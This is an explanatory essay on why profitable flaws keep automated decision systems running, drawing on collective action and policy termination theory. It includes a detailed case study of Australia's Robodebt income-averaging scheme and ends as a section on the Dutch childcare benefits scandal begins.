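# Why flawed automated decision systems are hard to retire once people profit from their flaws

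## What it means to retire an automated decision system, and who can gain from its flaws

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people or payments. Government agencies use these systems to assess benefit claims and recover debts, and companies use them to price insurance, screen advertisements and answer customers. All of them make errors, and some errors bring somebody money, savings or customers. Two of the best-known cases are Robodebt, which Australia used to issue welfare debts, and MiDAS, which Michigan used to accuse unemployed workers of fraud. Whoever gains from an error has a reason to keep the system running, and often has some influence over whether it is retired.

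The software can be simple. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) counts as automated both the airport gate that checks a passport and lets the traveller through, and the computer flag that an immigration officer weighs before deciding. A broader definition, cited in *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2024), covers any tool or formula that uses computation even to assist a government decision, which would include a caseworker's spreadsheet. Legislators have often used much narrower definitions. Of the 41 policy documents reviewed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Such a rule misses a system whose output an official signs without checking, so the definition needs the words "largely determines".

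An exploitable flaw is an error or weakness in an automated decision system, intended or not, from which someone can gain. Examples include a debt-recovery program that overstates debts and a payment program that never checks whether the claimant exists. Operators tend to find errors that cost them money, because someone is responsible for looking for losses in the accounts, but errors that bring in money look like good results.

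### Ways of stopping, and what there is to stop

A pause stops the system temporarily, after which it may resume. Repair removes the flaw while the operator keeps using the system. Rollback returns the system to an earlier version, which helps only if that version lacked the flaw. Decommissioning ends the system's use permanently. A pause or a decommissioning also calls for a fallback, a human or automated process that does the work while the system is off.

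*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly wider term, abandonment, which it defines as a decision by those with jurisdiction over an algorithm to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. This includes systems that were never put into use. Of the 40 disputed systems the paper examines, owners had abandoned 24 by the time of writing. One was RUGS, which Arkansas used to allocate hours of home care under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The algorithm cut many people's hours sharply. One recipient, whose cut no one in the state could explain, asked officials to decommission it and return to assessment by people. The state decommissioned RUGS three years later, against resistance from its own officials and after a state court had invalidated the algorithm.

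An automated decision system has three parts that may need retiring. The decision rule is the test or formula that produces the outcome. The software platform is what runs the rule and handles its results, including the databases, the case files and the program that prints the letters. The past decisions are the outcomes already issued, such as debts on the books or findings of fraud on a person's record. An agency can delete the rule but keep the platform ready for the next one, carry the old rule over to a new platform, or shut down both and go on collecting the debts they produced. Full decommissioning covers all three, and past decisions are the expensive ones to retire if the flaw brought in money.

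A platform can also remain in use elsewhere after one place stops using it. Dozens of American police departments used the crime-forecasting product PredPol, and Johnson and colleagues note that some dropped it while others did not. In the study of government, *Public policy termination* similarly distinguishes ending a governmental function from ending an organisation.

### Who gains

The beneficiary of a flaw is anyone better off because the flaw persists. There are five main kinds:

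- The operator gains when the system collects money it should not, or refuses money it should pay.
- A funder, such as a treasury, gains when those takings or savings relieve its own budget.
- A vendor earns fees for as long as the contract runs, and more if the contract pays by results.
- An outside party gains by learning what the system fails to catch.
- Users gain when the flaw gives them something they enjoy or would otherwise have to pay for.

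Those who gain from a system's flaws need not have planned them. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how, once a system takes people out of individual decisions, incentives shift from human outcomes towards financial and efficiency measures, and people are harmed without anyone intending it. The motive is also hard to document afterwards. Johnson and colleagues worked from public material, and they suspect that shareholder pressure and financial projections influenced some of the decisions they studied without appearing in that material.

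Two budget practices make funders and operators more dependent on a flaw. Booked savings are money that a budget counts as saved before the system has produced it, so stopping the system leaves a shortfall. Earmarked revenue is income from a system's decisions that is reserved for particular programmes or for the operator. The stopping authority is the person or body with the legal and practical power to turn the system off, such as a minister, court, regulator or chief executive. Retiring the system is hardest when the stopping authority benefits from the flaw or answers to someone who does.

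### An invented example

A hypothetical agency's system sends out 1,000 demands a month, each for $1,000, and 30% of them are false. Of the 300 people who owe nothing, 80% pay without appealing, because the letter frightens them or an appeal seems more trouble than it is worth. The other 60 appeal and win. The agency therefore keeps $240,000 a month that it is not owed, and after 24 months it has taken $5.76 million from 5,760 people. That sum is its refund liability, the amount it would owe if it admitted its past decisions were wrong.

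People successfully appeal 60 of every 1,000 demands, so a manager who relies on the agency's appeal statistics will estimate the error rate at 6% when it is actually 30%.

Suppose next that officials do discover the error and think there is a 50% chance that a court or parliament will eventually force them to repay. Assume for now that a forced refund costs the same as a voluntary one.

| Months of operation | People with a refund due | Cost of admitting the error | Expected cost of silence about demands so far |
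|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| 12 | 2,880 | $2.88 million | $1.44 million |
| 24 | 5,760 | $5.76 million | $2.88 million |

The expected saving from silence grows from $120,000 after one month to $2.88 million after two years. Interest, damages and legal fees would reduce that saving, but if the odds of a forced refund are even, it must cost more than twice as much as a voluntary one before disclosure is cheaper. The agency also becomes less able to pay. If all 700 genuine debtors pay, it properly collects $700,000 a month. After one month, it could refund everybody with about ten days of proper collections. After two years, the refund would take more than eight months of them, and the agency may have already spent the money it wrongly collected.

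The agency owes the $5.76 million in refunds whether or not it sends another letter, so the refund is not strictly a cost of stopping, and stopping keeps the amount from rising. But stopping publicly gives people reason to ask why, and an honest answer reopens every past decision. For an operator that cares only about money, the cheapest option is to drop the rule quietly and leave the old debts in place.

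### Small groups against large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with the same grievance, such as these 5,760, generally will not organise. He based this on the assumption that people are rational and self-interested, from which many social scientists had concluded that they would.

His argument depends on the idea of a collective good, a benefit that nobody can withhold from the rest of a group once one member has secured it. A ruling that all the agency's false demands are void would be a collective good. Suppose the ruling is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C* to obtain, and one member receives a fraction *F* of the benefit. That member gains by paying for the case alone only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*.

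In the invented agency, *V* is $5.76 million. If a court case costs $50,000, *C*/*V* is about 0.9%, and the group would recover about 115 times the cost by winning. But each of the 5,760 people would recover only $1,000, less than 0.02% of *V*, so none of them would spend $50,000 to sue alone.

If they shared the cost, each person would pay less than $9. But each would get the refund whether or not they contributed, and one missing contribution would not stop the case, so a self-interested member keeps the $9. Olson adds that larger groups cost more to organise. Before the case begins, somebody has to find the 5,760 people, communicate with them and bargain over who pays what.

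He sorts groups accordingly. A "privileged" group has at least one member with enough at stake to bear the whole cost alone. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who is not contributing, and it may or may not act. A "latent" group is so large that no single contribution noticeably affects anyone else. Latent groups act only in response to what he calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that individuals receive according to whether they contribute. He therefore concludes that small groups "can often defeat the large groups", even in a democracy.

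The political scientist David Truman had been more optimistic, arguing that the mere possibility of an injured public organising restrains the powerful. Olson replied that Truman still had to explain why any one member of that public would make the sacrifice, since one person's sacrifice would not decide the outcome.

The operator of a flawed system keeps the entire false gain and the vendor keeps its entire contract, so either is likely to pay for lawyers and lobbying without waiting for partners. The people harmed by the system form a latent group, so a long period without a challenge is likely. Any eventual challenge is likely to come from an organisation that already exists for another purpose, such as a trade union or legal aid office, since Olson held that the lobbies of large economic groups are by-products of organisations that draw their support from other functions. A law firm that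 takes a share of the winnings could also bring a challenge, because its stake is as concentrated as the operator's.

He himself thought the theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic or religious groups, where motives other than gain prevail. People whom a computer has wrongly accused of fraud may well fight out of anger, even when fighting costs more than they could recover. In Arkansas, affected people campaigned alongside legal advocates, and the press took up the case.

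### The transitional gains trap

Collective action theory explains who is able to fight better than it explains why a beneficiary who is making no unusual profit would fight so hard. The economist Gordon Tullock addressed this puzzle in 1975 with what he called the transitional gains trap. According to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*, his main example was the taxi medallion, the permit that some cities require for each cab.

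When a city caps the number of taxi medallions, fares rise above the level that open competition would allow, and whoever holds a medallion at that moment gets a windfall. Suppose, for illustration, that the cap adds $10,000 a year to what a cab earns and investors can get 5% elsewhere. A medallion will then sell for about $200,000, because that sum invested at 5% also yields $10,000 a year. The first holder sells and keeps the gain. The buyer has paid the full value of the privilege and earns only "a normal rate of return" (Holcombe, 2019, *Transitional gains and rent extraction*). If the city now abolishes the cap, the buyer loses $200,000 without having had a windfall.

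*Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock, 1986) makes a similar argument about state universities. The first students gained from holding a scarce degree. As enrollment grew, the advantage over going straight to work disappeared, but students enrolled at any given time would still have lost if the university had closed.

Gradual withdrawal does not obviously help. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, points out that few people would buy an asset certain to lose value, so phasing out New York's taxi restrictions might cause existing operators large losses while adding few cabs. Dublin gave new licences to established operators to sell to newcomers, which Kay thought eased the problem but did not eliminate it.

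The analogy with a flawed decision system is imperfect, because nobody buys and sells the right to issue false demands. But budgets can have the same effect as the medallion market. Once a treasury has booked the invented agency's false gain of $2.88 million a year and promised it to a hospital, the money goes to patients who had nothing to do with the system and do not feel enriched by it. The agency may have no surplus to show, but stopping the false demands still takes $2.88 million a year away from someone. On Tullock's reasoning, resistance should grow after budgets, prices or contracts have absorbed the gain, and much of it should come from people who can truthfully say that they are making no unusual profit. Stopping the false demands should therefore be easiest before the gain is absorbed.

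Kay's claim that such licensing does irreversible harm proved too strong. Living Economics describes how Uber and other ride-sharing firms brought the medallion market close to collapse in major American cities, and lenders foreclosed on many medallion loans. Medallion holders had strong reason to resist, but they could not prevent the loss because the threat came from outside the licensing system they had learned to defend.

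### Why programmes rarely end

Political scientists have studied the ending of public programmes, which they call policy termination, since the 1970s. Birchall's *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs* summarises a 1976 article in which Eugene Bardach judged termination "exceedingly difficult", seldom attempted and seldom successful. Programmes that do end either stop abruptly, usually through a single authoritative decision after a long political struggle and then a change of power, or slowly lose their resources.

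Peter DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, set out six reasons why public organisations and policies last so long. In a 1978 version, which Birchall goes through one by one, they run as follows:

- People with a stake in a programme dislike discovering that the thinking behind it was wrong, and governments dislike admitting mistakes.
- Founders design institutions to outlast them.
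- A programme that has lost its purpose can find another, as the March of Dimes, an American charity, did when it turned from polio to other diseases after the arrival of the Salk vaccine.
- Interested parties form coalitions against closure.
- The law demands due process, which takes time.
- Ending a programme writes off what has gone into it, and a replacement costs money to set up.

Most of this also applies to software. Admitting a mistake can make the operator liable for refunds. A platform can adopt a new rule when the old one is discredited. An agency that dismissed its caseworkers when the system arrived must hire and train others before it has a fallback. DeLeon proposed giving agencies internal incentives to evaluate their programmes and end the deficient ones, but an agency that profits from a flaw has an incentive to keep the system running.

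Some of these obstacles are weaker than they look. *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concludes that termination costs are generally not a compelling reason to continue a weapons programme that otherwise warrants ending. The office had examined the belief that cancelling a weapons contract may cost more than completing it.

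Proof that a programme has failed, however, may not be enough to end it. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, names cost, inefficiency and political ideology as the three grounds for ending programmes, and ranks ideology first. In a case Birchall takes from the literature, Japan kept isolating leprosy patients long after scientists knew that most of them did not need it.

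The most serious evidence against this pessimism comes from American federal agencies. An early count by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 had disappeared over half a century. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, showed that Kaufman's sample favoured durable agencies because it left out any that were both created and abolished between his two dates. Lewis found that more than half of 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards had ended by the close of 1997, and that a main cause was an agency's opponents coming to power. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), which covers the same period, finds that the risk peaks about five years after an agency starts work. It also finds that endings are less likely when deficits are high, which conflicts with the idea that governments close agencies when money is short. The effect would presumably be stronger still for a system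 that brings money in.

Yet the work often continued after the organisation ended. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and former role, even if staff and some functions carried on elsewhere, and he observes that functions usually pass to another body. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out its remaining functions. *The Dynamics of Policy Change* makes the same point about policies, most of which are replaced by new ones.

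This literature predicts that evidence of error will seldom be enough to retire a flawed system without a change of government or some other shift in power. According to one typology that Birchall reports, an organisation will be reformed or restructured when political will to close it is high but so is its capacity to resist. A profitable system under public attack is in roughly that position. It is likely to lose its name first and have its platform passed to a successor, while its past decisions stand until someone with power over the operator insists on reopening them.

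## Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was an automated debt recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the earnings that people on income support had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office, and it treated unexplained differences as overpayments. The Department of Human Services designed and operated the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for social security law and policy. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, records that the Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

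Most of what the public knows about the scheme comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

### How income averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so someone without work in a given fortnight gets help regardless of what they earned at other times. Employers, however, could report a single figure for the whole financial year. Income averaging divides that figure equally among the fortnights in the period.

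A person might earn A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She receives unemployment benefit in the other 13 fortnights, when she has no work, and declares everything correctly. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Now apply the income test for a single person on Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment payment, as it stood in 2017–18. The first A$104 of fortnightly income did not affect the benefit. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 reduced it by 60 cents. Leaving aside other rules, an income of A$1,000 gives:

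0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = 75 + 447.60 = A$522.60 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$6,793.80 for someone who owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which officials called a recovery fee, bringing the demand to A$7,473.18. Someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it in those 13 would owe the money but have the same annual total, so averaging produces the same debt for both people.

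The error was worst for people with irregular work. Students were a particular concern because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, according to an expert report to the Royal Commission described on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated by hand, according to a summary of Holmes's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure does not show how many people owed nothing.

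Officials had matched tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Holmes's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how a compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, recipients had to go online to explain discrepancies in earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If a recipient did not reply or could not explain the discrepancy, the system averaged the income and raised a debt. Many people who replied confirmed the annual figure in the letter, which was correct, without being warned that the system would then average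 it.

### From a proposal to booked savings

The conservative coalition that won office in 2013 had made debt reduction a priority, and compliance staff in Human Services were under pressure to find more overpayments. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and later prime minister, told an interviewer that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". He also made clear to senior officials that he wanted his portfolio to produce savings.

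The compliance branch already had a plan to use income averaging. Comparing tax and welfare records for three past financial years had turned up 866,857 possible overpayments. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to check them all. Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter. At that rate, about 520,000 cases would get no reply, and checking those by hand would have taken 26 years. The department could have hired more staff, but their wages would have used up part of the savings. With averaging, it could raise a debt against a person who had not replied without an officer checking the file.

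On 20 February 2015, Morrison approved further work on the idea in a minute that included the Department of Social Services' view that it would need new legislation. Less than two weeks later, Human Services had a draft cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was required. The final version, which cabinet's expenditure committee approved on 25 March, did not mention averaging or the legal advice. It included an assurance to ministers that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income or calculated overpayments. Holmes found this assurance false.

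In its May 2015 budget, the government booked savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the whole package, mostly from income matching, although the scheme was still at the pilot stage. The estimate also relied on officials' mistaken assumption that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant a similar number of debts. A discrepancy need not be an overpayment, and compliance officers had probably already recovered most of the money from the largest ones. The government nevertheless extended the scheme to five more financial years in its mid-year budget updates of 2015 and 2016. AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that the scheme was eventually meant to save A$4.7 billion, a total that appears to include these extensions.

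### Seven chances to stop

The responsible ministers and the heads of the two departments could have stopped the scheme at any time. A tribunal could cancel an individual's debt, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate and make recommendations, but only a court could force the government to stop.

The first warning came in late 2014, when lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging annual income across the year "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 a colleague strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, against the proposal, and she later agreed that the legal advice was unequivocal. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for compliance at Human Services, told the Royal Commission that he had always understood the advice, but he still removed the words "averaging" and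 "smoothing" from the draft brief to the minister. Abandoning averaging then would have cost the government only a forecast of A$1.2 billion in gross savings, because no budget yet relied on the money. Changing the law would have kept the savings, but Parliament would have had to alter retrospectively the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and Holmes thought this was certain to meet opposition.

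People who disputed their debts could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its members repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, and Human Services did not appeal. The lawyers who handled the cases knew about the rulings, but Holmes saw a need for a system to alert senior officials to significant ones, and for an accessible place to publish them. When the department lost a case, it lost only that debt, and the average Robodebt was about A$4,070. An appeal would have put every other averaged debt at risk, and any savings that depended on them. Like the invented agency, the department could concede to the few people who challenged it and keep collecting from everyone else.

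By the end of 2016 newspapers were full of complaints, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the online system. Holmes considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by then, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. The department used the pause to improve how recipients dealt with the system, but kept averaging. It was a bad time for a larger change, because the government had extended the scheme and booked further savings from it in December 2016. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, responded to the criticism with a media campaign that used information about individual recipients who had complained, which Holmes called an abuse of his power.

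The Ombudsman opened an inquiry the same month. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces Holmes's findings on the response. At a meeting on 16 January, Wilson did not tell the Ombudsman's staff that the 2014 legal advice existed. Her department eventually handed it over, along with more favourable advice that a lawyer had written under pressure in 2017 and a false explanation that the proposal had changed since the first advice. Officials withheld the instructions for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the explanation was false. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with legislation and policy, and the scheme resumed. An accurate answer would have threatened the savings still to come and raised the question of refunds for everybody who had paid since 2015. It would also have shown that Wilson's department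 had let the scheme run for 18 months against its own lawyers' advice.

Human Services had hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to help with the scheme's operational problems. PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it. By then, people inside government were realising that the savings would never reach the promised level. Officials had overestimated the number of debts and their average size, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. Removing averaging would therefore have cost the budget less than the published figures implied. But a finished report would have put the failings on record, and someone would have had to explain them to the ministers who had announced the savings.

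In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging could not, by itself, establish a debt. The department left it as a draft. That year Renée Leon, the new secretary of Human Services, also raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the chief counsel. If the Clayton Utz advice had been finalised, it would have been very hard to justify issuing another averaged debt, and the refunds due by then covered three years of collections. Holmes later recommended that if a department decides not to finalise legal advice, it must record the decision and its reasons within three months of receiving the draft.

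In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's two most senior legal officers, advised that aspects of income averaging did not comply with social security law. The government announced in November that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. Unlike in 2014, people were now suing. Victoria Legal Aid had brought a test case, in which the Federal Court ruled against the Commonwealth that November, and the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on 19 November. Stuart Robert, the minister by then, had kept defending the scheme in public with accuracy figures that Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes found he knew could not be right. She also rejected his account of how promptly he had ended the scheme, and credited Renée Leon, the head of his department, with taking the first steps to end it.

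Income averaging ended about five years after the first legal warning but only about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice, which made much the same legal point. In 2014 officials could keep the warning within two departments, but in 2019 the government faced opponents who could take the question to court.

Those opponents were an existing legal aid organisation and a law firm that would be paid only if it won, the kinds of opponent Olson's theory predicts.

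### Who gained

The Commonwealth both ran and funded Robodebt, and it gained in three ways. It collected money it was not owed, it could use that money until it paid refunds, and it could present a budget that looked healthier than it was. Ministers took political credit for the healthier-looking budget as soon as they announced the measure. Human Services also gained, because it had found the savings that the rest of government demanded of it. None of the official findings suggests that any public servant took money for themselves.

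The Commonwealth paid three private debt collection firms A$11.6 million in commission between 2015 and 2021. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* reports that Holmes saw a conflict between this incentive and the firms' duties to the people they dealt with. According to The New Daily (2023), the government passed the firms nearly 300,000 debts worth A$955 million, of which they recovered A$97 million. That works out to a commission of about 12 cents for each dollar recovered, whether or not the person owed the debt.

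Officials did not seem to know how much they relied on debt collectors. According to an Australian Senate committee report, the department first estimated that it referred about 10% of its debts to collectors, then around 20%, and finally told the committee that the figure was 42% for debts raised between July 2016 and February 2017.

The collectors could not decide whether the scheme continued, and A$11.6 million is less than 1% of what the 2015 package was supposed to save. The people who could decide had a much larger stake in the scheme because of the budget.

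### What the Commonwealth took and what it paid back

Robodebt had a net cost of about A$565 million, according to Holmes's accounting, which the prime minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The refunds began in 2020, when the government promised to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to repay what it had collected. The class action settlement described in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) was in addition to these refunds.

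| Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Savings expected from the 2015 package | A$1.7 billion | Tasmanian Times |
| Savings eventually planned | A$4.7 billion | AAP |
| Savings achieved (estimate) | A$406 million | Department of Social Services |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | A$971 million | Department of Social Services |
| Money recovered through unlawful debts | A$751 million | Federal Court of Australia |
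| Refunded by the time of the 2021 settlement | A$708 million | Federal Court of Australia |
| 2021 settlement, including legal costs | A$112 million | Federal Court of Australia |
| 2026 settlement, including legal and administrative costs | up to A$548.5 million | Beach |

The 2021 settlement mainly compensated people for being without their money, since the government was already refunding the debts. After legal costs, the 394,000 people who qualified received an average of about A$260 each. One in four got under A$50, according to Money Magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

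Justice Murphy, who approved that settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Many relevant documents had not come out in the case. The Royal Commission made thousands of them public, and in 2024 two members of the class sought to reopen the settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office. This civil wrong requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and would cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to those risks.

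The Commonwealth agreed to a new settlement before the court had decided that claim, and Justice Beach approved it in June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, which also covers the litigation funder's commission. People who had repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, and others can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead. For the first time, the settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. People who responded to a Robodebt letter with their own income records get nothing if officials then calculated the debt from those records. Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services, expects the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first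 individual ones in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Refunds and settlements come to as much as A$1.41 billion, or nearly 1.9 times what the Commonwealth recovered, excluding the cost of identifying the false debts. This ratio is just below the factor of two at which disclosure became cheaper for the invented agency, so an operator indifferent to the harm might still have chosen to say nothing. Evidence about what officials knew led to a second settlement almost five times the size of the first, which shows why officials who know about a flaw have more to fear from disclosure than those who have merely overlooked it.

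Even now, many victims will get nothing further. According to SBS, about 125,000 people registered, out of a class of around 648,000 in 2021, though some of the rest would not have qualified anyway. The litigation funder had far more money at stake than any one victim. In 2021 Justice Murphy had doubted that anyone would have financed the original case. Omni Bridgeway helped finance the attempt to reopen it, and the court awarded the company A$35 million. By August 2026 the company had gone to the appeals court over the payout, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

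### Deceit, hostility and the budget

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading officials at the Department of Social Services as they prepared the cabinet submission in 2015, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services when the scheme began; Annette Musolino, its former chief counsel; and Catherine Halbert, a senior official at Social Services. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because the admissions it had obtained from witnesses could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

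The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. Holmes found that he allowed cabinet to be misled, because he knew about the legal objection and failed to ask why it had disappeared from the proposal a few weeks later. Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* quotes the deputy commissioner who ran the later investigation as rejecting the view that he "should have realised" the proposal was misleading. She also heard evidence that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, when a thorough examination had found no better information. That evidence makes his belief that averaging was an established practice more plausible, but it does much less to justify the scheme, which applied averaging automatically and without that examination.

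Individual deceit mattered. If cabinet had known in March 2015 that the plan required retrospective legislation, ministers would have had to fight for it in Parliament or give up much of the money. But the dishonesty of two officials does not explain the unappealed tribunal rulings, the uncollected PwC report or the draft advice of 2018. Two other officials who pushed the idea forward, both in the compliance branch, wrongly believed that a section of the Social Security Act permitted averaging, and Holmes could not conclude that either had meant to mislead cabinet.

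Jacob Priergaard, in *Not my debt* (2024), looks for the cause in institutions that long predate these people. He describes Robodebt as the latest in a series of compliance measures that officials had been adding, each extending the last. He traces the pattern to the rules for making the Commonwealth budget, the separation of welfare policy from welfare delivery, and the way Human Services organised its work on fraud and compliance.

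*How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, a summary of research from the Australian National University, explains how budget rules encouraged the scheme. Every year the central departments require agencies to find savings and to offset any new spending. A department that makes policy can propose changing who is eligible for a benefit or how much it pays. Human Services only delivered benefits, so it could either work more cheaply or enforce the rules more strictly. Data-matching appeared to do both, and ministers could present it as recovering money from people who should not have had it. In the decades before Robodebt, governments introduced new compliance measures almost every year. As the easier savings ran out, the next measure had to reach further back in time or use less labour, and Robodebt did both.

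This accounts well for the scheme's origin and for Human Services' decision to rewrite its proposal instead of withdrawing it when lawyers objected. Holmes's own evidence supports it, since she found that people throughout the government regarded social security as a dependable source of savings. It explains less well why the scheme was unlawful. Budget demands had been the same for some 30 years, yet until 2015 a person still examined the evidence before the department raised a debt. Priergaard does not treat the outcome as inevitable either.

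Hostility towards claimants may explain part of the difference. Holmes thought the scheme reflected a view of welfare recipients as a drag on the economy, and she found that ministers had encouraged an impression of widespread fraud when the evidence showed very little. That attitude makes it easier to assume that people who ignore a letter have something to hide, and to dismiss those who complain. But some of the scheme's harshest features also had a financial purpose. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters because calls cost money and the savings depended on people using the website. Holmes also observed that both sides of politics had used anti-welfare rhetoric, so rhetoric alone is a weak explanation for what happened in 2015.

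The budget seems to be the best explanation for why the government adopted Robodebt, but it is least able to explain the years after 2017. Officials could see by then that the savings would fall far short, yet the scheme continued for more than two years. Cancelling it would still have left some gap in the budget, but reluctance to admit a mistake probably mattered more as time passed. Ministers had defended the scheme publicly, officials had misled the Ombudsman about it, and the sum to refund was growing. Concealment therefore seems a better explanation for why the scheme lasted so long.

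### What changed afterwards

Labor, then in opposition, won the 2022 election and set up the Royal Commission within three months. The averaging rule had already been dropped and most of the refunds made, so the change of government did not stop Robodebt, but it brought the internal documents into the open. Those documents led to the second settlement and the corruption findings.

Holmes made 57 recommendations. Several address the budget process that had let the scheme through. She recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go to cabinet with the proposal. Departments should also document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from compliance measures. She asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which people could seek review of automated decisions and read a plain explanation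 of how the system works, and independent experts could examine its rules. She also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems.

Services Australia records that in November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, in full or in principle. The other was to repeal the exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, so it made no recommendations of its own. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced its predecessor in October 2024. Parliament also amended the Privacy Act that year. From December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people.

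Under a disclosure rule of this kind, Robodebt's victims would have learned that a computer was involved, which most of them could guess, but not that the calculation was unlawful. The requirement to attach legal advice to budget proposals better addresses what went wrong in 2015, because ministers would have seen the legal objection before they counted the savings in the budget. It would have helped less in 2017 or 2018, when the savings were already in the budget and the new advice concerned a scheme that cabinet had already approved.

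The ANU summary argues that the recommendations cannot prevent a repeat unless the government also reforms the budget process and brings policy and delivery closer together, because an agency that only delivers benefits still has to find savings every year. Automated errors in the welfare system have also continued. The Point's *$5 billion in incorrect pension payments prompt calls to end "shoddy" automation* reports an audit finding that Services Australia made A$5 billion in incorrect age pension payments between 2022 and 2024.

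## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly pursued thousands of parents, mostly between 2005 and 2019. Its benefits service, Dienst Toeslagen, demanded back whole years of childcare benefit from parents who had made a small mistake or none, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

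Robodebt's false debts came from one formula, whereas the harm in the Dutch scandal had three sources: a harsh interpretation of the law, a risk model that selected claims for checking, and a funding deal that required the checks to recover at least as much money as they cost. The three began and ended at different times, though accounts of the scandal often conflate them.

A committee chaired by former minister Piet Hein Donner examined the service's conduct and gave its final advice in March 2020. A parliamentary inquiry into the scandal followed that December. A second inquiry, published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, covered thirty years of fraud policy and examined the finances in more detail than the other two investigations.

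### Paid in advance, reclaimed later

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of working parents who apply, and covers a larger share for those with lower incomes. It pays monthly advances based on figures the parents provide, then sets the final amount after the year ends, when it knows what they earned.

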